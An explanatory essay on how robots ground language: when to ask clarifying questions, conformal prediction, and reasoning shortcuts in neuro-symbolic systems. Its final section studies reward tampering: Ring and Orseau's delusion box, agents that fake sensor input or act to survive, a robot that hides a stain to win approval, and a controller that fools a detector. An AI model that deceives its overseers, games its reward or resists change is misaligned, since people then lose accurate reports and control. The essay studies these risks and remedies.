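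The words "this is a cylinder" don't rule out that the object is also a cube. The robot infers that it isn't a cube because the user objected when the robot picked it up. The user also points at the object. In principle the gesture could indicate a part of it, as in Quine's rabbit problem, but the robot's vision software has already divided the scene into whole objects.

### Blocks and apples

Rubavicius and colleagues compared SECURE with two simpler agents. One could ask questions but ignored the logic of words such as "the two", and the other could only act and learn from corrections.

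Each agent moved blocks in a simulator, following instructions such as "move every red cube to the left of the one cylinder". It started with no words for colours, shapes or textures, and faced 60 tasks in a row with up to five attempts at each. Both agents that could ask questions earned significantly more reward than the one that couldn't. SECURE scored on average 5% better at picking out the objects a word applied to than the agent that ignored the logic, and 10% better than the one that relied on corrections.

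In a variation where the agents started with a bias against applying the texture words, the differences in recognition disappeared. This makes sense because the logic mostly helps an agent rule out objects that a word doesn't apply to, and these agents already tended to rule objects out.

The second experiment used a real robot arm and four arrangements of apples, each with exactly two Granny Smiths. The instruction was always to put the two Granny Smiths in a basket. The researchers ran all 24 possible orders of the four arrangements. An agent gained a point for each completed task and lost points for questions and mistakes, so the highest possible total was four.

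| Agent | Total reward | Recognition score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | −3.70 ± 0.53 | 50.5 ± 3.7 |
| Questions without logic | −3.45 ± 0.72 | 45.1 ± 3.1 |
| SECURE | 0.47 ± 0.44 | 51.6 ± 4.0 |

SECURE earned far more reward than the corrections-only agent, but was hardly better at recognising granny smiths. Its advantage came mainly from asking a better question. The agent without logic tended to ask, "Show me a granny smith", and then needed several corrections. SECURE asked, "Show me the two granny smiths", and the answer identified exactly the apples it had to move. A robot lost one point for asking this question and gained one for completing the task, so if it asked every time it would have scored zero. SECURE scored 0.47, which is only slightly better. The experiment is good evidence that the logic helps a robot choose its questions, but weak evidence that it helps a robot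 learn what a granny smith looks like.

### When is a question worth asking?

A question takes up the user's time, while acting on a guess risks a mistake. SECURE counts success as 1 and failure as −1, so acting on a guess that is right with probability *p* is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

For the red mug, *p* was 0.71, so acting is worth about 0.43. Suppose a question costs 0.2 and the owner's answer settles the matter. Asking first is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the robot should ask. More generally, if a question costs *c* and a failure costs *L*, the robot should ask when

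*c* < (1 − *p*) × (1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the chance of a mistake times the difference in value between success and failure. At *p* = 0.95 and *L* = 1, it is 0.1, so the robot should go ahead. But if the mug contains somebody's medicine and *L* is 9, the right-hand side rises to 0.5, and the robot should ask even though it is 95% sure.

This calculation covers only the present task. A robot that will fetch the red mug every morning has more reason to ask on the first day. SECURE therefore scores each possible action on a weighted sum of its expected reward and the information it should provide, and learns the weights from experience. It penalizes a question more if the user has more objects to point to or more words to interpret. "Show me the two granny smiths" therefore carries a larger penalty than "Is this a granny smith?", but the answer tells the robot which of the apples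 are granny smiths instead of classifying only one.

Questions about properties also differ in how much information they provide. If four mugs are equally likely and two are red, asking whether the intended mug is red yields one bit of information. If only one is red, the same question yields about 0.81 bits. The system in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) considers both this kind of information gain and how easily people can answer a question about each visual attribute.

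All of this depends on *p*, and robots increasingly get their probabilities from language models, which are often overconfident.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works even with badly calibrated scores, because it checks how those scores have performed in similar cases.

Suppose engineers collect 19 typical kitchen requests and note the correct action for each. A language model scores the possible actions for every request, and the engineers record the score it gives to the correct one. They take the second-lowest of these scores, say 0.2, as a threshold. On a new request, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.2. If fetching the ceramic mug scores 0.55, the glass mug 0.30 and the bowl 0.10, the robot keeps the two mugs as options and asks which one the owner wants. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out.

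If the new request comes from the same source as the other 19, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The robot discards the correct option only if it comes last or second to last, which has a probability of 2/20, so the robot keeps it 90% of the time. In general, for *N* calibration cases and an acceptable error rate ε, the engineers compute 1 minus the score of the correct option in each case and sort the results from smallest to largest. They round (*N* + 1)(1 − ε) up to a whole number and take the value in that position as *q*. The robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − *q*.

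In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied this method to robots that plan with language models. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". One request was to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest score that any correct step in the sequence received, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

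They tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%. They compared it with a method that adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a set level. They tuned that level so that both methods produced the same share of correct plans.

| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
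| Adding up confidence | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target with fewer questions, though it still asked in two-thirds of the trials. With a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, it asked in 86% of cases to reach the same share of correct plans. The guarantee holds for any model, but users have to answer more questions when the model is weaker.

### What later studies added

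Ivanova and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each with an ambiguous and a clear version, and tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on 800 examples from the set. The robot typically either never asked for help or always did. In most cases, having the language model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" captured what the user wanted more often than the conformal methods did. The language models tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

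But the study also illustrates that the method's guarantee is only an average over all requests, a weakness that better models won't remove. A robot could reach 85% by being right about every clear instruction and only 70% of an equal number of ambiguous ones, where it most needs to ask.

Other researchers have tried to improve the scores before calibration. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options pass the threshold, so its robots ask for help less often. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy have the model first list what the user might have intended. If someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the list has to include the possibility that the person may be left-handed.

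Yuan and colleagues also deal with robots that plan correctly but fail to complete the task. KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it plans, but in the kitchen trials the robot failed to carry out about one in eight correct plans. Yuan and colleagues' robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A model then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". If a movement is the only option that passes the threshold, the robot makes it. If several options pass, it asks what the user wants. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take over and correct the movement, then learns from the correction.

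They tested this on a real robot arm that put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. In 20 trials with ambiguous instructions, the robot succeeded three more times when it could ask for clarification than when it never asked, a gain of 15 percentage points. In the cup task, people had to intervene during 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when they chose when to step in.

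Vision-language models don't seem to ask enough questions on their own. *CLARA* (2026) found that, without specific guidance, these models overestimate their ability to interpret vague commands. Prompting them to ask questions brought the results closer to what users wanted, although the tests used images, not a moving robot.

A clear answer helps only if the robot's movements depend on it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested the vision-language-action model π0.5 in simulation. On tasks where the scene largely showed which object to handle, the model succeeded in 91% of trials with the proper instruction and 31.6% without a meaningful one. On tasks where the scene was ambiguous, it succeeded in 5.8% of trials without a meaningful instruction. The networks that the study tested encoded information about the instruction, since a simple classifier could identify the type of prompt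 with over 99% accuracy, but their behaviour often didn't depend on it.

### What the guarantee assumes

Conformal prediction requires new situations to resemble the calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which applies the method outside robotics, proves how much the guarantee can weaken if they don't. Let ρ be the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has in the old and new settings. A guarantee of 1 − ε then falls to

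1 − ε − ρ.

If 5% of requests in the calibration kitchens involve glass mugs and 25% do in a new home, ρ is at least 0.2, and a guarantee of 85% drops to 65% or less. The robot may do better but is not guaranteed to. Engineers also rarely know ρ before the robot has spent time in the new home.

The option list also has to contain the right answer. KnowNo's "option not listed here" lets the user supply a missing action, but only if that option passes the threshold when the right action is missing. The language model also knows the scene only from a text description. If the vision software missed a mug behind the kettle, the description may list only one mug, and the model may treat the request as unambiguous. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes an accurate list of objects and a user who answers faithfully.

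Even after an accurate answer to its question, a robot may still be unable to tell which object a person means. If it asks, "The ceramic mug or the glass one?" and the owner says "ceramic", the robot has to find the ceramic mug with the same vision software as before. An owner who points to the mug gives the robot more information.

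## Can a system act correctly while its symbols stand for the wrong things?

If the only ceramic mug in the house is also the only white one, a robot asked for the ceramic mug can fetch the right one every time even though its symbol for "ceramic" stands for white things. Nobody will notice the error until someone buys a white plastic mug, which the robot might then fetch instead.

Researchers have studied such failures most precisely in neuro-symbolic predictors, where a neural network maps an image to named concepts and fixed rules map those concepts to a decision. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as a situation in which such a system makes accurate predictions that comply with its rules by grounding its concepts incorrectly.

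### From image to concepts to decision

Take a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. A network looks at the image from the car's camera and gives each concept a probability, for example 0.9 for `red_light` and 0.2 for `pedestrian`. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the system gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. In general, for an image *x* and a decision *y*,

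P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*c* | *x*), summed over every combination of concepts *c* from which the rules derive *y*.

To train the network, engineers usually record the right decision for each image but not the concepts in it, because labelling every concept is expensive. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make the recorded decisions more probable. The concepts are latent variables, which the system must infer because it never observes them. Training therefore determines when `pedestrian` is true, whereas a programmer would decide this in an ordinary program. The variable's name doesn't affect the result.

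Engineers like these systems because they can build safety rules into the decisions, reuse the concepts with new rules, and look up which concepts led to a decision. The last two benefits depend on the concepts standing for what their names suggest.

### Two ways to read three digits

Suppose a network sees pairs of handwritten digits, reads each picture separately and learns only from the sums. The training data contain two kinds of pair: a 0 with a 1, labelled 1, and a 0 with a 2, labelled 2. If the network reads the three digits as *a*, *b* and *c*, it has to satisfy

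*a* + *b* = 1 and *a* + *c* = 2.

The correct reading, 0, 1, 2, does this, but so does 1, 0, 1, because 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. Since digits can't be negative, these are the only two solutions. A million more pictures of the same two pairs wouldn't help the network choose between them. A pair of zeros labelled 0 would, because it requires 2*a* = 0 and the false reading gives 2.

Without that pair, the mistake might show up only when someone reuses the network for multiplication and gets 1 as the answer to 0 × 2.

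Here the network may use the right strokes and still assign them the wrong number. This differs from the better-known shortcuts in machine learning, where a classifier relies on something irrelevant in the image, such as a watermark.

### When the rules change

In the driving case, the network can turn on `red_light` for both red lights and pedestrians, and never turn on `pedestrian`. The rule treats the two concepts alike, so every decision is still correct, even if the training images include every combination of lights and people. This is a practical problem similar to Quine's indeterminacy of reference, except that a new rule can distinguish the two interpretations.

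Suppose a company puts the same network into an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. During an emergency, someone steps into the road and the network reports a red light, so the ambulance drives on. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) uses a similar case to argue that a correct answer doesn't show that a system interprets its symbols as its users do.

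The shortcut also makes the car's explanations false. When the original car stops for a pedestrian, the decision is right, but the record wrongly gives a red light as the reason. An engineer reading the record after a near miss would look for a traffic light that was not there.

Formal verification has the same weakness. An engineer might want to prove mathematically that the car always stops for pedestrians. The proof software needs a definition of "pedestrian" that it can compute with, and in neuro-symbolic verification a trained network supplies it. If that network never turns on `pedestrian`, the statement "whenever `pedestrian` is on, the car stops" is true of every possible image, so the proof succeeds without showing that the car stops for people in the road.

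Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that shortcuts do no harm if the system only needs to make accurate decisions that obey the rules. That is fair for a car that will always drive under the same rules in the same conditions. But engineers who want only such decisions have less reason to give the network named concepts.

### Counting the shortcuts

Four factors determine which false readings survive training.

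- **The rules.** If two yes-or-no concepts A and B give the label 2A + B, each of the four combinations has its own label and no shortcut is possible. If the label is "A or B", three combinations share one label.
- **The training data.** The pair of zeros removed the false reading of the digits.
- **The training objective.** If the network also has to redraw each picture from its concept, it can't read both 0 and 2 as 1, because it would have no way to tell which of them to draw.
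- **The network's design.** A network that looks at both pictures at once can read every pair that sums to 10 as (8, 2) without learning to read digits, an example from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026). A network that reads each picture separately can't do this.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned these factors into a count. Let β be the function from concepts to decisions, and let α be a function that replaces each true combination of concepts *g* with the combination that the network reports. The network fits the data perfectly if

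β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of functions α that meet this condition, minus one for the correct reading.

The concepts `pedestrian` and `red_light` have four combinations. One leads to "go", and the network has to report it correctly. The other three lead to "stop", and the network can report each of them as any of the three. That makes 3³ = 27 readings, of which 26 are shortcuts. If we add a third concept, `green_light`, and let the car go only when the light is green and nothing else is present, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and the number of shortcuts rises to 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542. These counts are for training data that already contain every combination, so collecting more images would not reduce them.

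The network's design can greatly reduce the number of shortcuts. Suppose the label records whether two binary digits differ. Two combinations give "same" and two give "different", so there are 2² × 2² − 1 = 15 shortcuts. If the network has to apply the same reading to each digit separately, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

A shortcut can shift all the values at once instead of swapping two. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with three symbols, where each is one more than the last and 0 follows 2. The correct reading is 0, 1, 2, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also fit. Swapping any two values breaks the pattern, so an engineer who tested only swaps would wrongly conclude that the rules allow a single reading. Counting the wrong readings can also overstate the variety of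 mistakes, since *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) treats readings related by a symmetry, such as this shift, as one failure under different labels.

Takemura and colleagues prove that checking a set of rules for shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. In practice, their software checked eight benchmarks with up to 21 concepts, each in about half a second or less. On both driving benchmarks, it stopped counting after finding 10,000 alternative readings. They described each driving task with only a few synthetic examples, so a full data set might rule out many of these readings. To remove every shortcut from one of the driving tasks, their procedure had to fix the meanings of all 21 concepts, one at a time.

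### What the impossibility result assumes

Yang, Wei and colleagues proved in 2024 that a network can make every decision correctly and still have unbounded error on the concepts, however much data the engineers collect. This holds if any decision in the data can follow from more than one combination of concepts.

The proof assumes that the true concepts contain everything relevant to the decision, that the system applies the rules correctly, and that the network can learn any function from images to concepts. It also measures error with a logarithmic penalty, which becomes infinite if the network gives the true combination a probability of zero, even in only some of the images. So "unbounded" doesn't mean that every concept is wrong. The proof also doesn't show that training will find such a network, only that such a network is consistent with the recorded decisions.

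The assumption about the network is the easiest to avoid. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved in 2023 that a network can learn the right concepts from labels alone if it processes each object separately and in the same way, and if a pair of identical objects gets a different label for each concept. Sums meet the second condition, because two zeros give 0 and two ones give 2, but the data have to include such pairs. The label "same or different" doesn't meet it, because two zeros and two ones are both "same".

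### What networks learn in practice

Marconato and colleagues (2023) first tested whether networks learn shortcuts even when they could learn the correct concepts. They trained three well-known kinds of predictor (DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks) to add two digits, using training data that included every possible combination. They collected 30 networks of each kind that fitted the data almost perfectly, and between 83% and 100% of each group had learned a shortcut. No networks learned a shortcut when they had to read each digit separately.

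Reading the digits separately was not enough to identify them correctly when the training data were incomplete. In a second test, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a network misses something or reports it wrongly. The three kinds of predictor scored between 85 and 99 on the sums and below 1 on the digits.

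The third test used images of real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The researchers used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the decisions obey the rules.

| Training | Score on decisions | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Decisions, with a penalty for using too few concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Decisions and labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
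| Labelled concepts only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Shortcuts account for only part of the low concept scores. Even with labelled concepts, the network's concept score was only about 60, partly because the labels were poor for some concepts, such as those relevant to left turns. But the labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the decision score by three, so an engineer who compared these networks only by their decisions would choose one with worse concepts.

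### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, which takes a lot of work. A second task can also help, and so can prototypes, which Andolfi and Giunchiglia combined with neuro-symbolic predictors in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025). The table shows how much each remedy improved DeepProbLog's concept scores. The first two results come from the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, and the others come from Andolfi and Giunchiglia.

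| Remedy | What people supply | Test | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled concepts | Concept labels for the training images | Driving | 39 → 61 |
| Second task | Products as well as sums | Digits | 0 → 99.8 |
| Prototypes | One labelled image per concept | Digits | 4 → 96 |
| Prototypes | One labelled image per concept | Coloured shapes | 25 → 94 |
| Prototypes | 126 labelled images | Driving | 8 → 16 |

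The two driving results aren't directly comparable because the same kind of predictor started at 39 in one study and 8 in the other.

In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misread the rest. Labelling every example of a few concepts may help very little. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and every 9 in the digit test, DeepProbLog's concept score was only 1. It rose to 98 when they also trained the network to reconstruct its input and penalised it for using too few concepts, but with the same three measures the Semantic Loss predictor scored only 35.

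Labels are most useful where the possible readings disagree. Takemura and colleagues describe four pictures of the digits 0 to 3, where the first and last digits sum to 3 and so do the middle two. If each digit occurs once, eight readings fit these sums. Labelling the first picture leaves two of them, and also labelling the second leaves one.

A second task rules out false readings if none of them fits both tasks. In the example with 0, 1 and 2, adding the products is enough, because the false reading gives 1 × 1 = 1 for a pair whose product is 0. In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues discuss another case, with one pair made up of 4 and 5 and another of 3 and 2. Swapping 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 changes neither the sums nor the products, so their statement that the two together leave only the correct reading isn't quite right. The network would also have to learn which digit in each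 pair is larger. Outside arithmetic, engineers may struggle to find a natural second task.

Sometimes an extra rule is enough to stop symbols from standing for the wrong things. Adding a rule that a light can't be red and green at once prevents the car's network from reporting a pedestrian as a red light when the person crosses in front of a green one. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) proposes a softer version, in which general knowledge about the concepts favours some readings during training without excluding the others. Neither approach needs concept labels, but someone has to know what to add, and nobody can add a rule to arithmetic that would help a network read digits.

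Prototypes are averages of a few labelled examples, like those SECURE used to recognise granny smiths. During training, an unlabelled image has to satisfy the rules and stay close to the examples it resembles. This works if images of the same concept end up close together inside the network, as handwritten 4s probably do. Pedestrians are harder because they may be half hidden, far away or in a crowd, which may be why prototypes helped so little with driving. The gain there, from 8 to 16, was also smaller than the variation between runs.

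### Uncertainty between readings

If a shortcut can't be removed, the system can at least be unsure about the concepts that the shortcut affects. In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), the ideal is to give equal probability to all the readings that the data can't distinguish.

Many networks can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because they store a separate probability for each concept. Suppose two binary digits have the label "different". The network should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. If it stores a separate probability for each digit, it can only give each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1. That also gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of 0.25 each, so the label "same" gets a probability of 0.5.

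A method called *bears* avoids this by training several networks, usually five to ten, and rewarding them for interpreting the concepts differently. In the driving case, one network may classify a pedestrian as a red light while another classifies a red light as a pedestrian. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence for both concepts but high confidence for green lights, on which the networks agree. The method needs no concept labels, but training several networks takes more computing. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, and it matched or improved on *bears* in tests.

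This helps engineers choose which concepts to label first, though it doesn't remove the shortcut. It could also make the ambulance safer, since a 0.5 probability of a pedestrian is a good reason for the planner to brake. Unlike an ordinary belief state, this average also reflects some doubt about what `pedestrian` stands for, but only among the readings that the networks happened to find. If all the networks merge pedestrians with red lights in the same way, their outputs will agree and the average will assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

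### Learned rules and large pretrained models

All of these results depend on fixed rules. If a system also learns its rules, the concepts and the rules can both be wrong in ways that cancel out. In an example from the survey by Marconato and colleagues, a system has to output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even. The training pairs are two even digits, two odd digits, and an odd digit followed by an even one. The system could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtract the second from the first, which gives the right answers of 0, 0 and 1. But it answers −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, a combination missing from the training data. Labelled concepts help less here, because a system can learn the right concepts and still learn the wrong rule.

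Agents that learn by trial and error can develop shortcuts too. Umili and colleagues studied agents in a simulated world that had to, for example, visit a pickaxe and a gem before a door while avoiding lava. Because the pickaxe and the gem play the same role in the task, an agent can swap the two concepts and still earn the full reward. The swap becomes a problem when the agent gets a new task that needs only the gem.

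Large pretrained models are harder to assess. A vision-language-action model has no list of named concepts and no fixed rules, so the counting formula does not apply to it. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to work partly like training on labelled concepts and partly like learning many tasks at once. For example, a model that has to match millions of pictures with their captions probably needs to separate colour from shape, and a caption that mentions a pedestrian but no traffic light is evidence against merging pedestrians and traffic lights into one concept.

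They also cite studies in which vision-language models failed to identify some basic visual concepts, so engineers can't simply rely on these models for cheap labels. In 2025, Stein and colleagues found a closer parallel to reasoning shortcuts when they prompted language models to extract symbols from an input and write a program that used them to solve a task. Some of the symbols didn't match the input, but the answers were often correct. These errors have a different origin from reasoning shortcuts, because no fixed set of rules made the false symbols fit. It is still unknown whether large pretrained models learn reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and finding out will require a theory that doesn't start from a known list of concepts.

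## Why might it be risky to take the link between agent and world for granted?

A network that labels pedestrians as red lights has a faulty link to the world, but its designers could find the fault by checking its concepts. Some researchers see a further danger in the theories that designers rely on. A theory that starts from a set of observations, a set of actions and a goal can't represent a failure in whatever connects these to the world, so people who trust the theory may not look for such a failure. At least six arguments support this view, though they start from different premises and some are much better than others.

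### A goal about observations

Suppose the kitchen robot earns a reward of 1 whenever its camera shows a mug on the tray. It could fetch a mug, or it could hold a photograph of a mug on a tray in front of the lens. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the second option a general form in 2011. They added a "delusion box" to the formal interface. The surroundings produce an observation *o*ᵉ, the box applies a program *d* to it, and the agent receives

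*o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ).

At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can choose a new *d* with every action. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use the box.

A reinforcement-learning agent maximises its reward. Let *P* be the probability it gives to such a box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because a working box delivers a reward of 1 every time. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1, which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

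*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

This threshold is about 0.67 if honest work earns 0.5 on average and 0.91 if it earns 0.9, so a robot that does its job well has to be more confident that cheating would work.

A goal-seeking agent gets a single payoff when its observations indicate that it has reached the goal, and the payoff halves with every step of delay. If fetching the mug takes ten steps and faking it takes two, the agent will fake it whenever *P* exceeds 2⁻⁸, or 1 in 256. A prediction-seeking agent will use the box to produce observations that are easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. Only this agent avoids constant use of the box, because the box would hide the kitchen it wants to learn about.

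Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The box already guarantees full reward, so the only remaining threat is a change to the agent's program. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI doesn't value survival because it lacks a living organism's drive to sustain itself. But an agent without that drive can still have a reason to survive if it has to keep running to collect its reward.

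The argument applies mainly to agents that plan to maximise future reward and understand what the box would do. Training a robot with rewards doesn't necessarily produce such an agent, because training strengthens whatever the robot did before it got a reward. A robot that has never held up a photograph has not learned that doing so brings a reward.

Designers can also change what the planner maximises. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the agent applies its present scoring rule to the outcome it predicts, rather than predicting the score it will receive after carrying out a plan. The agent then has no reason to tamper with the rule, because the present rule gives that plan a low score. To prevent the trick with the photograph, though, the rule has to score the predicted kitchen rather than the predicted image, because the photograph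 would still give the image a high score.

This moves the goal from the robot's observations to its model of the world, which then has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who sees a pistol on the table, models it as a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

### A goal about the world

Suppose the owner wants a clean mug for a guest. Nobody observes cleanness directly, so the owner infers it from how the mug looks and smells and from remembering that it has been through the dishwasher. This makes "clean" a latent variable in the owner's model. The robot has a different model, and someone has to settle which of its variables, if any, corresponds to "clean". AI safety researchers call this the pointers problem.

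Suppose the robot's model contains three candidates for what counts as success: the owner will approve a photograph of the mug, the mug has no visible stain, or the mug carries few bacteria. Success is worth 1, and the robot loses 0.01 for the time it takes to turn the stain towards the wall, 0.05 for wiping the mug with an old cloth and 0.20 for washing it in hot water. The table shows the value of each action under each candidate.

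| Action | Owner approves the photograph | No stain on the mug | Few bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the stain to the wall | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Wipe with an old cloth | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Wash in hot water | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each candidate has a different best action. The owner approves all three photographs, so the robot can't tell from the approvals which candidate is right. Better planning doesn't help either, because it only makes the robot more likely to find the best action for the wrong candidate.

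The owner wants the mug to *be* clean, not just to believe that it is. The mug's cleanliness is a latent variable, Z, with value U(Z) to the owner, who can act only on an estimate, E[U(Z) | evidence]. A robot that maximises the owner's estimate will hide a stain by turning it to the wall. A robot that predicts results with the owner's model will repeat the owner's mistakes, such as the belief that a quick wipe kills germs. If the robot uses its own, better model, that model may contain nothing that matches "clean".

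Sometimes a person's goal refers to something that doesn't exist. Before germ theory, many people wanted to keep their homes free of miasma, the bad air they thought caused disease. A robot in 1840 could not have removed any miasma, but it would have been wrong to conclude that its owner wanted nothing it could provide. People still wanted to avoid disease after they stopped believing in miasma. A robot could perhaps learn how people revise goals that rest on a mistake, and ask when it isn't sure. This works well for miasma, but it's less helpful when people have never faced the choice before or would disagree about it.

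If the robot learns its goal from its owner, it also needs a pointer to the owner. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a learning system could reliably identify "humans" in the world. They imagine a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. A system that aims to satisfy people's wishes could have a reason to hand it out, since that wish is easy to satisfy.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects the premise, which underlies much of this work, that a utility function can capture what people value. It argues that the mechanisms behind our values evolved at different times and respond to different aspects of a situation, so no single function could score an outcome. That may be right, but the robot in the mug example already has trouble locating a single wish. If most of our values are implicit, as the paper also argues, pointing to them is harder still.

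### When the agent's model changes

A link between an agent's goal and the world that works today may break when the agent gets a better model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms as clearly defined objects, which leaves the goal undefined. In the paper, "ontology" means the set of things an agent's model contains.

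A household robot could have the same problem after a software update that replaces the category "mug" with "ceramic cup", "travel cup" and "measuring jug". The owner's standing instruction to put every mug in the dishwasher would no longer determine whether a travel cup with electronics in its base should go in.

De Blanc proposes a way to translate goals from an old model to a new one. If U gives a value to each state of the old model, and φ maps states of the new model to states of the old one, then a new state *s* has the value U(φ(*s*)). Where the match is unclear, φ gives a probability for each possible old state. De Blanc chooses φ, together with a map in the opposite direction, so that the two models match as closely as possible on the results of each action and on what the sensors will show.

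In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. He ran a simple search ten times, and the table shows the matches from the best result. The last column applies the same matches to a different goal, standing in the second of the original four cells.

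| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal stays the same because the sensors can detect the right end in both models. A goal about one of the inner cells becomes blurred because those cells all look the same. This is discouraging for goals such as "clean", because the method works best for goals the agent's sensors can already check. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and it assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and motors.

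Demski and Garrabrant have a good reply to the physics example. Everything people value seems to belong to high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs and can stay the same when our knowledge of physics changes. For example, people still wanted warm rooms after the discovery of quantum mechanics. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they would still like to know what happens to values if the high-level model changes, as it does with the travel cup. If an engineer installs the update, somebody can at least check the old instructions, but nobody has that chance when an agent revises its own categories while it works.

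### An agent inside its own environment

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate their main argument with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, presses buttons, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the environment she acts on. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than the world she is trying to model, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

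The formal interface describes Alexei's situation, but every real robot is in Emmy's. The robot can change its own observations by accident and without any special device, because its camera, cables and memory are objects in the kitchen. It might splash sauce on the lens or knock the camera against a shelf. If the knock turns the camera by one degree, the robot will misplace a mug one metre away by about 1.7 centimetres, which is enough to make the gripper miss the handle. A designer can add the camera's angle to the states in the robot's model, but only after thinking of it. Because the model has to fit inside the robot, it will always leave something out, as it left out the garden in the search for the mug.

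The parts of an agent can also work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that chooses actions and uses those beliefs to track its success. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may do best by fooling the first. They concede that it isn't very realistic to treat the parts as agents with their own goals, but ordinary training could have a similar result. If engineers train a controller to raise the output of a mug detector, the controller may learn to hold a bowl at an angle at which the detector classifies it as a mug.

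Everitt and colleagues suggest one remedy, which is to change where the feedback comes from. In standard reinforcement learning, feedback about a situation comes from that same situation, so a situation that breaks the reward sensor can look excellent. If the robot learns the situation's value from elsewhere, such as a camera in the hall, it can discover that the high reward was false.

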